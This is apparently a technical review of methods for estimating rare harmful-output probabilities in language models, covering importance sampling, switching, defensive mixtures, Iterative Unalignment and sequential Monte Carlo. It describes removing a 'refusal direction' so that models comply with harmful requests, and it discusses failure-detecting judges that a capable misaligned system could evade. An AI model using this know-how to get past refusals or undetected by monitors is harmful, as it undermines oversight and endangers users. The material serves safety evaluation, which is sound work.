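Suppose a million base-model outputs contain one failure by route A and nine by route B. The average weight of these ten failures is 0.81 and the brute-force estimate of μ is 10⁻⁵, so for N = 1,000 the relative variance is about 81, which gives the correct relative standard error of 900%. Even one base-model failure would probably be enough to reveal the problem, because it has a 90% chance of being from route B, and its weight would then be 450,000 times that of each failure in a typical batch. But at μ = 10⁻⁹, finding one failure takes a billion base-model outputs on average.

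Red-teaming or incident reports can supply failures with less computation, since scoring a known output takes only one pass through each model. If the output's weight is larger than N·μ̂, the total weight of the failures in the batch, drawing that output once would have more than doubled the estimate. In the two-route example, N·μ̂ is 0.001 and a failure by route B has a weight of 0.9.

Failures collected in this way aren't a random sample of the base model's failures, so they can't show how much probability a neglected route holds. A strange output can have a huge weight even if its route contributes little to the total failure probability. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* similarly points out that a sampler can reach every region without giving each one the right relative probability.

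An evaluator can also plant a failure with a known probability. For example, a test version of the base model could, with probability ε = 10⁻⁶ at the start of each reply, hand over to a model f that always fails in a chosen way. The test model's probability for any output is still easy to calculate:

p_test(y) = (1 − ε)·p(y) + ε·f(y)

Planting a failure route raises the model's failure probability by almost exactly ε when μ is small. Somebody who doesn't know the route then builds a proposal and estimates the new probability. If the estimate doesn't rise by about 10⁻⁶, the method has missed a route of that size. The test is fair only if the planted route is about as hard to find as real ones, and it can't cover routes nobody has imagined.

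Yang and colleagues ran a similar small experiment. They trained a proposal to produce the token "connect", then counted other tokens as failures too. The estimation error grew as they added tokens that the proposal had not learned to produce.

### How to score a method whose errors are heavy-tailed

When reference probabilities are available, a standard way to summarise the errors of many estimates is relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over K repeated estimates. The squared term is at most 1 for an underestimate, even an estimate of zero, but it is 81 for an estimate of 10μ and 9,801 for an estimate of 100μ. The true value of the measure can therefore depend on overestimates that are too rare to appear in the test.

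With 1,000 draws per run in the two-route example, the true relative mean squared error is 81. But there is an 82% chance that route B never appears in twenty repeated runs, and then the measured error is about 0.81. The method then looks better than one that always gives three times the true value, which scores 4, and slightly better than one that always answers zero, which scores 1.

Yang and colleagues found a real case of this. Among tokens of widely varying rarity, one with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ had the worst estimates, which were scattered and mostly too low. That same token also showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo in relative mean squared error.

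They use quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of the absolute error in orders of magnitude:

E₀.₉₅ = 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated runs

A value of 1 for this measure means that at least 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. In the two-route example the measure is about 1, which correctly describes a typical run. The measure excludes the worst 5% of runs, so a rare enormous overestimate doesn't change it. An estimate ten times too low also counts the same as one ten times too high.

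Parulekar and Liu wanted a measure that could penalise underestimates more heavily and stay finite when an estimate is zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss for a single event is

B(μ, μ̂) = ∫ (t − μ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to μ̂

The integral adds up the distance from the true value μ at each point between μ and the estimate μ̂, giving more weight to small probabilities. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates by the same factor equally, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Its suggested default is 0.01 times the smallest reference probability, divided by the largest error factor of interest.

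To combine events of different rarity, they multiply each loss by μ^(α − 2 − γ) and take the average. With γ = 0, the same relative error counts about equally however rare the event is, and a positive γ gives more weight to the rarest events. They suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for comparing methods, and α between 3 and 6 with γ between 1 and 2 for auditing catastrophic risks.

The table gives the losses for single estimates with γ = 0, treating ε as negligible except at zero.

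| Estimate | Relative squared error | Absolute log error | Shifted-Power loss, α = 1.5 | Shifted-Power loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Finite, depends on ε | Finite, depends on ε |
| μ/10 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 10μ | 81 | 1 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 90μ | 7,921 | 1.95 | 15.2 | 3.51 |

The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an evaluator who is uncertain about μ minimizes expected loss by reporting their expected value of μ. If they thought μ was equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴, they would do best to report about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under squared error on a log scale, the best report would be 10⁻⁵, which is five times lower.

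The choice of α can change which method has the lower loss. On one of eight prompt distributions, with a one-layer model, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method had a loss of 6.2 at α = 1.5, against 58 for QLD. At α = 2, splitting had a loss of 11.4 and QLD 5.3, because QLD tends to overestimate and the higher α penalizes overestimates less. A ranking of estimators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates.

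Both measures require the true μ, so they can grade a method on test events but can't check a new estimate.

### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far assumes that Φ correctly identifies failures. With a fallible judge, the estimator converges to the probability that the judge reports a failure. If the judge misses a fraction m of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless outputs, both measured under the base model, that probability is

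μ_judge = (1 − m)·μ + f·(1 − μ)

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs, μ_judge is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Missed failures make the estimate too low. A judge that misses half of them only halves the estimate, but one that fails to recognise route B would reduce it tenfold.

The weights depend only on the two models' token probabilities, so they don't show whether the judge was right. When the judge is wrong, more samples bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. A brute-force reference that uses the same judge has the same error, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Angell and colleagues list their language-model judges as a potential source of error and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that a judge doesn't detect.

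People can check for false alarms by reading flagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights because they contribute most to the estimate. Missed failures are much harder to find. If somebody reads 1,000 unflagged outputs from the base model and finds no failures, the total probability of missed failures could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times an estimate of 10⁻⁶. Reading unflagged outputs from the proposal is more likely to reveal missed failures, but only of the kinds that the proposal tends to produce.

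## How well do proposals built for language models keep their weights stable?

Importance sampling on language models started with the study behind ARC's post, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024). The study uses random prompts and single-token outputs. One of its two importance sampling methods uses gradients to decide which prompt tokens to make more likely. The other uses a Markov chain to search through prompts, changing them a little at a time. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, describe importance sampling as the best-performing method in that study. According to Yang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues have since made the computation more efficient in the same setting.

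In that setting, the output adds no factor to the weight. Two studies from 2026 build proposals for longer random outputs. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations and limit how much of the output the steered model generates. Yang and colleagues retrain the model and penalise it at every token for departing from the base model.

### A steered copy of the model

A model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers, and Angell and colleagues use this to find a "refusal direction". They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They repeat this for different layers and token positions, then use separate requests to choose one candidate. Removing the chosen direction should make the model comply with harmful requests without changing its predictions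 much on harmless ones.

The proposal is the same model with a fraction of this direction removed from its activations at every layer and token. It needs no training but requires access to the model's weights. Removing more of the direction makes failures more common but also moves the proposal further from the base model, so the proposal often removes only part of it. For studies of sycophancy and hallucination, the proposal instead adds a direction for the trait.

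Steering acts on every token, so the weights should collapse on long answers unless something limits how much the steered model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Angell and colleagues use the switching and token-level mixing described earlier to limit this difference.

### Switching back to the base model

When the steered model generates only the first s tokens, the probability ratio for each later token is one, so the weight w of the whole output equals the weight of those s tokens, however long the output is.

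The cost is that the base model has to complete the failure by itself. Given an opening, it does so with a probability equal to the prefix value V, so the relative variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/N) · ( E_q[w² V]/μ² − 1 )

where the average is over openings from the steered model. Suppose the base model agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 replies, gives a harmful answer in 10% of the replies that begin this way, and never gives one otherwise. Then μ = 10⁻⁴. If the steered model always writes an agreeing opening, in the base model's proportions, every opening has weight 0.001 and V is 0.1. A relative standard error of 10% takes 900 draws, compared with about a million for naive Monte Carlo.

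If the base model completes only one in 1,000 of these answers, μ falls to 10⁻⁶ and the same precision takes about 100,000 draws, compared with 100 million for naive Monte Carlo. This is about 1,000 times fewer draws, as in the previous case, because the steered model makes only the opening more common, and anything unlikely that has to happen after the switch is as rare as before.

Switching therefore suits failures that depend mostly on an early choice, such as whether to refuse. It would help much less with an agent that works normally for 2,000 tokens and then deletes a database, because moving the switch to just before the deletion would put all the earlier ratios back into the weight.

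An evaluator who doesn't know where to switch could choose s at random for each output. The probability of an output with switch point s is p(y)/wₛ(y), where wₛ is the weight of its first s tokens. If the evaluator picks each s with probability πₛ, the correct weight is

w(y) = 1 / Σ πₛ/wₛ(y), with the sum running over the possible switch points

This takes no extra model runs, because scoring the output under both models already gives every wₛ. It also limits each output's weight to 1/πₛ times its weight under s, the best switch point for that output.

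### Mixing tokens and mixing whole outputs

Angell and colleagues point out that when the two models are mixed at each token, any positive share α for the base model keeps the KL divergence from the base model to the mixture finite. But the only general upper bound on the weight of an L-token output is α^(−L), which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for 500 tokens with α = 0.1. The corresponding bound on the KL divergence is about 1,150 nats, which is too large to help in choosing a sample size.

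For the idea of mixing, they cite a 1988 thesis by Hesterberg and a 2000 paper by Owen and Zhou. Statisticians call the classical version a defensive mixture. Like the combined proposals described earlier, it mixes whole outputs instead of tokens, but one of its components is the base model. If the base model writes a share α of the outputs, the probability of an output is

q_def(y) = α·p(y) + (1 − α)·q(y)

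The probability q_def(y) is never less than α·p(y), so the weight p(y)/q_def(y) never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10 for outputs of any length. The evaluator has to use q_def in the weight for every output, including those sampled from the base model.

The limit on the weight also limits the variance. Since w ≤ 1/α, the mean square of w(y)Φ(y) is at most μ/α, which gives

Var(μ̂)/μ² ≤ (1/N) · ( 1/(αμ) − 1 )

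A defensive mixture with α = 0.1 never needs more than about ten times as many outputs as naive Monte Carlo, but only 90% of its draws come from the altered model. Token-level mixing has no comparable guarantee on long outputs, and it weakens the altered model's bias towards failures in every draw.

The guarantee is modest, though, because it comes from drawing a tenth of the outputs from the base model, and those outputs almost never contain a rare failure. In the two-route example, adding 10% of the base model to the proposal leaves the probability of route B at about 10⁻⁵. A run of 1,000 draws would still miss route B 99% of the time, and its estimate would then be ten times too low.

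A defensive mixture also raises ESS over all samples. The mean squared weight can't exceed 10, so ESS should be at least about a tenth of N in a large sample. This bound on ESS doesn't apply to the failures alone, nearly all of which come from the altered model.

### Choosing the settings

The steered proposal's three settings are the steering strength, the switch point s and the mixing share α. Angell and colleagues choose all three jointly using the cross-entropy method, a standard technique from rare-event simulation. The method searches for the settings φ that minimise KL(q*‖q_φ), which is the quantity D in Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size threshold e^D. Reducing D by one nat therefore divides the threshold by about 2.7.

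Nobody can sample from q*, so they estimate the divergence by importance sampling. They draw k outputs using randomly chosen settings, identify the failures and calculate

loss(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ) ln q_φ(yᵢ)

where the weight w compares the base model with the random ensemble of proposals. The loss is low for settings that give high probability to the failures the base model is most likely to produce. Evaluating a new φ takes one pass over the existing outputs and no new sampling.

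The weights in this loss can also collapse. If two outputs hold most of the failure weight, the best settings are those that suit these two outputs. A low D doesn't guarantee low variance, as with the proposals that favour token A over token B.

The selection uses 10% of the requests, about 31 of the 313, and picks one proposal per model for all of them. This takes much less compute than tuning a proposal for each request, but a proposal that works for most requests could give too little probability to the failures of a particular one.

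### How much the comparison with brute force supports

The main test uses the five safety-trained models and the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Angell and colleagues draw 1,000 outputs per request from the selected proposal, and most of the estimates agree with the reference estimates from 10,000 outputs. Their 10- to 20-fold reduction corresponds to drawing 1,000 or 500 outputs instead of 10,000.

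The true saving could be larger than the measured saving, because the reference estimates are noisy, with a relative standard error of about 32% at μ = 10⁻³.

The measured error also depends on how very low estimates are handled. Angell and colleagues raise any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. When μ = 10⁻⁴, a naive run of 500 draws finds no failures 95% of the time, and its estimate of zero then counts as an error of two orders of magnitude. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the error would be one order of magnitude. The floor also hides the worst underestimates, because an estimate of 10⁻¹² counts the same as one of 10⁻⁶.

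The selected settings gave a lower mean squared error than other steering strengths on every model tested. Unless the errors are scaled by μ, this measure mostly reflects requests on which failures are fairly common, so a proposal could have the lowest error and still perform badly on the rarest failures.

Another check is more convincing, at least for high estimates. They reworded each request 25 times, picked the version with the highest estimated failure probability and sampled from the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 100 outputs per request included at least one harmful answer for 61% of the reworded requests, against 11% of the originals. On Phi-4, the figures were 31% and 5%. This was a demanding check because choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates favours overestimates, so many of the chosen versions could have turned out to be safe.

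The method also worked on milder failures. In tests of sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each trait, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

Steering without mixing or switching may be less reliable. Pernice and Aranguri, who describe neither, sampled from a copy of Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed. They found that importance sampling was worse than an extrapolation method at identifying which prompts ever lead to failures.

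### What supports an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹²?

Angell and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording of it, 300 million times higher. Failure probabilities might really be that sensitive to wording, but collapsed weights could also produce such a difference.

With 1,000 draws, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means the failures' weights add up to 5 × 10⁻⁹. Every sampled failure was therefore at least 200 million times as likely under the proposal as under the base model. We would expect this if failures were extremely rare and the proposal made them common.

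But a long output can reach the same ratio through small differences in wording. If the steered model gave each of an output's 300 tokens about 7% more probability than the base model did, the weight would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The base model might fail far more often in slightly different words, which the steered model rarely uses. In the two-token example, the typical weight at 2,000 tokens was 3 × 10⁻⁹ even though every output counted as a failure.

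Knowing the switch point would help distinguish these explanations. If the steered model wrote only 20 tokens, the same weight would mean that each token was on average about 2.6 times as likely as under the base model. This could easily happen if the steered model began by agreeing to a request that the base model almost always refuses, but small differences in wording would be a much less plausible explanation. Angell and colleagues do not report the selected switch points.

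The paper doesn't state the output length either. Some of its example answers stop mid-sentence, which could reflect a length limit or shortening for print. It also reports no ESS, largest-weight share or other weight statistic, so a reader can't tell whether an estimate comes from hundreds of failures with similar weights or from one.

If the estimator is unbiased, μ is above 5 × 10⁻¹³ with 90% confidence. If none of 10,000 base-model outputs failed on this request, μ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The available evidence gives only these limits, which are almost nine orders of magnitude apart. An evaluator could learn more by repeating the estimate with an earlier switch point. If the estimate rose sharply, the later ratios were probably making the original estimate too low.

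For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero, although one rewording has an estimate of 0.14. An estimate of zero normally means that none of the proposal's outputs failed, so it isn't evidence that the base model never fails.

### Training the proposal to fail

Yang and colleagues call their method Iterative Unalignment. They add small trainable matrices to the model's weights, a technique called LoRA, and adjust these matrices over 300 training steps with 128 new outputs per step. The objective for each step is the average over the batch of

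S(y) − λ·R(y)

where S rewards progress towards the failure, R penalises departures from the base model, and λ sets the balance between them.

They call S a surrogate. The indicator Φ is useless at first because almost no outputs fail, so the surrogate has to give a signal even on harmless ones. If the failure is that a token v appears anywhere in the output, the surrogate is the average log probability that the proposal gives to v:

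S(y) = (1/L) Σ ln q(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to L

The surrogate can increase at every position, whether or not v ever appears. It doesn't need to match the failure exactly, but it should be high for every kind of failure. If it is also high for some harmless outputs, the evaluator wastes some samples. If it is low for one kind of failure, training can move the proposal away from that kind and leave it under-covered.

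For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, one suggested surrogate rewards the delete command alone. The failure can't happen without that command, so the surrogate covers every route to it, although some attempts to delete data will lack the permissions. It is less clear what surrogate would work for a judged failure such as harmful advice, which has no single necessary word. Steering avoids this problem, but it needs examples of the behaviour, and choosing its settings requires outputs that fail.

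### A penalty at every token

The penalty R compares the two models' full next-token distributions after each prefix of the output:

R(y) = Σ KL( q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ), for t = 1 to L

The penalty's average over the proposal's outputs is exactly KL(q‖p), and each prefix provides information about the whole vocabulary instead of just the sampled token. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, a small disagreement between q and p that persists through a long output can add as much to it as a large disagreement at a single token. These small, persistent disagreements cause the weights to collapse on long outputs.

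Yang and colleagues tried several alternatives. A penalty calculated on the base model's outputs did not stop the proposal from concentrating on a few failures, because almost none of those outputs were failures. A penalty applied only to failing outputs did nothing in the early steps, when no outputs failed. They also tried summing the chi-square divergence at each token, without the squared prefix weights that the exact formula requires. In the comparison they show, this spread the failures' weights over many more orders of magnitude than the KL penalty did.

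The KL penalty has a drawback, which is that it also discourages useful changes. Yang and colleagues split it into four parts:

KL(q‖p) = r ln(r/μ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − μ)) + r·KL(q_E‖q*) + (1 − r)·KL(harmless part)

The last term compares the two models' distributions over harmless outputs. The first two terms come from making failures more common. With r = 0.5, their sum rises from about 2.8 nats at μ = 10⁻³ to the 9.7 nats calculated earlier for μ = 10⁻⁹. A value of λ that suits a fairly common failure may therefore prevent the proposal from ever reaching a rare one.

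When λ was fixed at too small a value, the proposal concentrated on a few failures and severely underestimated the failure probability, while too large a value meant that the proposal rarely produced failures.

### Using ESS to set the penalty

Their solution is to adjust λ during training according to the ESS ratio, which is ESS divided by the number of samples:

new λ = λ · exp( 0.01 · (target − ESS ratio) )

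Until 10% of a batch fails, the ratio covers all 128 outputs and the target is 0.005. After that, it covers only the failures and the target is 0.1. λ starts at 10 and can't fall below 0.1. If the weights are more uneven than the target allows, λ is supposed to rise.

With these settings, however, the rule can do little to strengthen the penalty. Even if one output held all the weight, the ESS ratio would be 1/128, or 0.0078, which is above the first target of 0.005. In the first phase, λ can therefore only fall, by up to 1% per step. In the second phase, it can rise by at most 0.1% per step, or 35% over all 300 steps. The rule mostly relaxes a strong initial penalty when the ESS ratio is above its target, so λ's starting value of 10 probably accounts for much of the stability.

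The second target is also hard to interpret when failures are scarce. With 13 failures in a batch, complete collapse gives a ratio of 0.077, only slightly below the target of 0.1. The ratio distinguishes good batches from bad ones much better once half the batch fails. The in-event ratio settled at its target in the training run that Yang and colleagues plot.

### Results at 10, 30 and 50 tokens

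Yang and colleagues test 319 combinations of model, length and failure event. In 246 of them, the failure is a single token appearing anywhere in the output. In another 63, a classifier scores profanity by adding up a value for each word fragment, and in the other ten, three tokens must appear. The base models are GPT-2 Small and an instruction-tuned Gemma-2.

For GPT-2 Small, the table shows averages over ten single-token events per length, all with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. At the sample sizes shown, 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the reference. Times are for one A100 GPU.

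| Output length | Samples needed | Naive Monte Carlo samples | Training time | Total time | Naive Monte Carlo time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.7 days |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 12 days |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 18 minutes | 37 minutes | 25 days |

Training uses 38,400 outputs, far more than the final estimate, so it accounts for nearly all of the time at 10 and 30 tokens. Even with training included, the method is about 1,750 times faster than naive Monte Carlo at 10 tokens and 950 times faster at 50. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, it needs over a million times fewer samples at every length, not counting training. The precise references make these large improvements much easier to trust.

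At 50 tokens, the average total time is 2,235 seconds, which is surprising because training takes 1,067 seconds and 1,103 draws should take only 28 more. All these averages are geometric means, which average the logarithms, so a few events that need far more computation can affect the sample size and the time differently.

Both averages are consistent with nine events needing about 330 samples each and one needing about 64 million, or with eight needing about 180 each and two needing about 1.6 million each. In either case, most events at 50 tokens were no harder than those at 10 tokens, but the method largely failed on one or two of the ten. The per-token mismatch calculated earlier from these sample sizes would be too high for a typical event and far too low for the worst ones.

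Across all lengths and both models, the method needed fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo for 230 of 235 single-token events, and at least 1,000 times fewer for 58% of them. The variation between events matters more to an evaluator than the average, because someone measuring a new failure won't know whether it belongs to the easy majority or the exceptions.

Small samples give rough estimates. With 128 draws after training, the average 95th-percentile error was 1.17 orders of magnitude for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. For a typical event, 95% of estimates were therefore within a factor of about 15 of the reference.

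### Larger models and more complicated failures

Even at 10 tokens, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small, and training took 45 minutes instead of four. Yang and colleagues suggest that its larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2 Small) may be partly responsible. They did not test Gemma-2 on longer outputs.

Failures that required several tokens were also harder. In the rarest examples, the words "the", "was" and "connect" all had to appear within ten tokens of GPT-2 Small's output.

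| Failure event | Reference probability | Samples needed | Naive Monte Carlo samples | Saving in samples | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three words in that order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | 2.4 million | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| The three words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,096 | 805,000 | 196 times | 11 times |

The second event is about three times as likely as the first, but estimating it took more than three times as many samples. The stated order accounts for only about a third of the second event's probability, so the proposal also has to cover the other five orders. A proposal that learned only the stated order would give an estimate about three times too low, and its weights would not show the error. Real failures can probably happen in more than six ways.

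Training isn't worthwhile for common failures. For three-word events with probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or more, the method took longer overall than naive Monte Carlo, even though it needed fewer samples for the final estimate.

For the profanity classifier, the savings at 10 tokens were a factor of about 540 on GPT-2 Small and 120 on Gemma-2, not counting training. Savings persisted at 50 tokens on GPT-2 Small, but that event had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻³, so it is a weak test of rare failures.

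### Why cross-entropy search failed at 50 tokens

Yang and colleagues also searched for proposals using the cross-entropy method, but these searches gave no measurable advantage over naive Monte Carlo on single-token events in 50-token outputs. The version that worked best on short outputs draws 128 steering vectors each round and generates one output with each. It then keeps the 30% of vectors with the highest surrogate scores and moves the centre of the search halfway towards their average. On 10-token outputs, this version gave substantial savings at some levels of accuracy.

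The search rewards progress towards the failure but doesn't penalize departures from the base model. A vector that adds a small mismatch at every token can therefore score well while producing very uneven importance weights, and the problem gets worse as outputs get longer. Yang and colleagues got better results when they trained the same kind of steering vector with gradients and their penalty, so steering itself doesn't explain the search's poor results. However, retraining the model's weights kept more of the savings than steering did when they required greater accuracy.

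The classical version of the method, which weights the selected outputs by p/q, made three test events only 1.4 to 8.8 times as likely after 300 rounds of retraining at 10 tokens. Two of these figures are each based on a single failure. Retraining without the weights concentrated the proposal on the few outputs already sampled, and the resulting estimates of μ were far too low.

These results don't directly undermine Angell and colleagues' selection step, because they choose only three settings, for failures that their steered models already produce, rather than searching thousands of dimensions for a failure that never appears. But their loss also uses importance weights, so it could become unreliable if the ensemble of steered models rarely produced the base model's typical failures.

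### What the two studies establish about length

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Five safety-trained chat models | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
| Failures | Harmful or misaligned answers, according to a judge | Chosen tokens, or a word-based profanity score |
| Output length | Not stated | 10, 30 and 50 tokens for GPT-2 Small, 10 for Gemma-2 |
| Tokens that affect the weight | Those before the switch, number not stated | All |
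| Lowest probability with a useful reference | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Weight statistics | None | ESS during training and some weight distributions |

The evidence for stable weights is strongest for single-token failures in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, but even there the method seems to have failed badly on one or two events in ten. Angell and colleagues study failures much closer to those that matter in practice, but their results don't establish a maximum output length for stable weights. If the steered model generated only the first few tokens, their success shows that early tokens largely determine whether these models give harmful answers. If it generated whole answers, their success shows that steering can preserve the right proportions over many more tokens.

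Yang and colleagues also made their test harder than necessary by multiplying the ratios for all L tokens. When the failure is the appearance of a single token, the ratios after its first appearance could be left out. Longer outputs might therefore be feasible when a rule can identify the failure early. When a judge has to read the whole output, their test with the full product is the relevant one.

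The three lengths tested also don't isolate the effect of length, because the target tokens differ between them. The gap of 40 tokens is also small compared with the hundreds of tokens in an ordinary answer. A more informative test would track the same target tokens at output lengths of 50, 200 and 500 tokens, with reference probabilities from the first-hit estimator.

This would be feasible on GPT-2 Small. Training time grew in proportion to output length between 10 and 50 tokens. If that continued, one proposal for 500-token outputs would take about three hours to train, and the 64,000 draws that Yang and colleagues use to evaluate each proposal would take another four and a half hours. Training and evaluating proposals for ten events would take about three days on one GPU.

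Larger models would take much more compute, because each failure event needs its own proposal. At the same rate of growth, training one Gemma-2 proposal for 300-token answers would take about 23 hours. Training a separate proposal for each of 313 requests would take around 7,000 GPU hours. Angell and colleagues instead use one steered proposal per model for all 313 requests.

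## Does resampling partway through an output prevent collapse?

Steering and retraining both generate complete outputs before the evaluator uses the weights, so the evaluator may generate hundreds of tokens for an output whose weight turns out to be negligible. The standard remedy in particle filters is to resample while the samples are still growing. The general method is called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). At its best, SMC turns exponential growth in the required sample size into linear growth. For rare failures, this also requires a good estimate of which unfinished outputs are likely to fail.

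### Extend, weight, resample

SMC on text extends N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. Each particle starts empty with a weight of 1, and the method then repeats four steps.

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the proposal q.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the ratio p/q for its new token.
3. Calculate ESS from the current weights. If it is above a threshold, return to step 1. Septier and Peters (2015), in *Langevin and Hamiltonian based Sequential MCMC for Efficient Bayesian Filtering*, give 30% to 60% of N as a rough guide.
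4. Otherwise, record the average weight and draw N particles with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. Reset all the weights to 1 and return to step 1.

For example, four particles with weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 have an ESS of 2.3, or 57% of N, so a threshold of 60% would trigger resampling. The average weight is 2, so the heavy particle would receive 2.5 copies on average.

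When all the outputs are complete, the estimate is the product of the recorded averages A₁, …, A_R and the final average over failures:

μ̂ = A₁ × A₂ × … × A_R × (1/N) Σ wᵢ Φ(yᵢ)

The recorded averages preserve the information that resetting the weights would otherwise erase, so the estimate is unbiased for any N.

### From exponential to linear growth

The two-token example shows the largest possible gain from resampling. The tokens are independent, each with a chi-square divergence of 0.02, and every output counts as a failure, so the true failure probability is 1. Without resampling, the relative variance at 500 tokens is (1.02⁵⁰⁰ − 1)/N, or about 20,000/N.

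With resampling after every token, the estimate is a product of 500 separate averages. Each has a variance of 0.02/N, and they are independent of each other, so the relative variance is

(1 + 0.02/N)⁵⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 10/N

The product of averages equals an average over all N⁵⁰⁰ ways of splicing the sampled tokens together. Splicing works here because any token can follow any other.

| Tokens between resamplings | Relative variance at 500 tokens | Particles for a relative standard error of 10% |
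|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/N | 1,000 |
| 50 | 17/N | 1,700 |
| 100 | 31/N | 3,100 |
| 250 | 281/N | 28,000 |
| No resampling | 20,000/N | 2,000,000 |

Occasional resampling achieves most of the reduction in variance. An ESS threshold of N/2 would trigger it about every 35 tokens and give a relative variance of about 14/N. Reaching 10% precision at 2,000 tokens would take 4,000 particles with resampling after every token, and about 10¹⁹ outputs without resampling.

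### When an early choice fixes the ending

For text in which tokens depend on one another, we need a more general formula. Let q*ₜ be the distribution of the first t tokens among the base model's failures, and let ηₜ be the distribution of the particles' first t tokens just after step 1. If the evaluator resamples after every token and N is large, standard theory gives

Var(μ̂)/μ² ≈ (1/N) Σ χ²(q*ₜ‖ηₜ), for t = 1 to L

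The variance grows linearly with length if every term stays below a fixed limit. Resampling on the ratios p/q makes the particles resemble the base model's ordinary outputs. The terms then stay small only if the prefix value is similar for all prefixes, however long, which means the beginning of an output must have little effect on the chance of failure. Statisticians call this property forgetting. It is plausible for many physical systems, where the state a month ago barely helps predict the current state.

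Text often violates this condition. In the earlier example, the base model agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 replies and gives a harmful answer in 10% of those, so μ = 10⁻⁴. Suppose the proposal agrees half the time. Agreeing particles then have a weight of 0.002 and refusing ones have a weight of about 2, so resampling removes nearly all the agreeing particles and undoes the proposal's steering.

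Later resampling adds more variance. Only about one particle in 1,000 now agrees, and this share changes by chance each time the evaluator resamples. Each term of the sum after the first is at least 999, so over 500 tokens the relative variance is at least about 500,000/N, compared with 10,000/N for naive Monte Carlo. An ESS threshold reduces the number of resamplings but doesn't protect the agreeing particles.

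### Length and dimension

Some well-known results suggesting that SMC overcomes high dimensions concern a different kind of growth. Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011), in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions*, study a target with d coordinates, all present from the start. Their method uses tempering. It starts with a flattened version of the target, formed by raising its density to a small power, and increases the power to 1 in d small steps. At each step, a Markov chain also moves every coordinate.

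With a fixed number of particles, ESS then settles at a random value between 1 and N as d grows, even without resampling. The total computation is proportional to Nd² instead of exponential in d. The number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to d, or the weights collapse. The proof assumes independent coordinates, and Beskos and colleagues leave systems that evolve over time to further research, so the result gives no guarantee for particles that grow from left to right and never revise their early tokens.

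Finke and Thiery (2021), in *Conditional Sequential Monte Carlo in High Dimensions*, find that the number of particles in a related algorithm has to grow linearly with the number of time steps but exponentially with the dimension of each step. Generating text one token at a time is the favourable case because it has many small steps. If the evaluator resamples only every 250 tokens, each step becomes a 250-token importance sampling problem, which is why the variance in the table rises sharply.

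### Scores that look ahead

To keep the agreeing particles, the evaluator needs to resample according to where a prefix is likely to lead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, introduced learned scores for this purpose in language models. The scores are called twist functions, and statisticians had already used them in other kinds of particle filter. A twist function ψ gives each prefix a positive number, and the weight for a new token becomes

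wₜ = [p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)] × ψ(y₁…yₜ) / ψ(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

At the last token, Φ(y) replaces the score in the numerator, and the empty prefix has a score of 1. Over a whole output, every score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the scores cancel and leave p(y)Φ(y)/q(y). Any positive scores therefore give an unbiased estimate. Bad scores only increase its variance, but *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* warns that the number of samples needed can become impractical.

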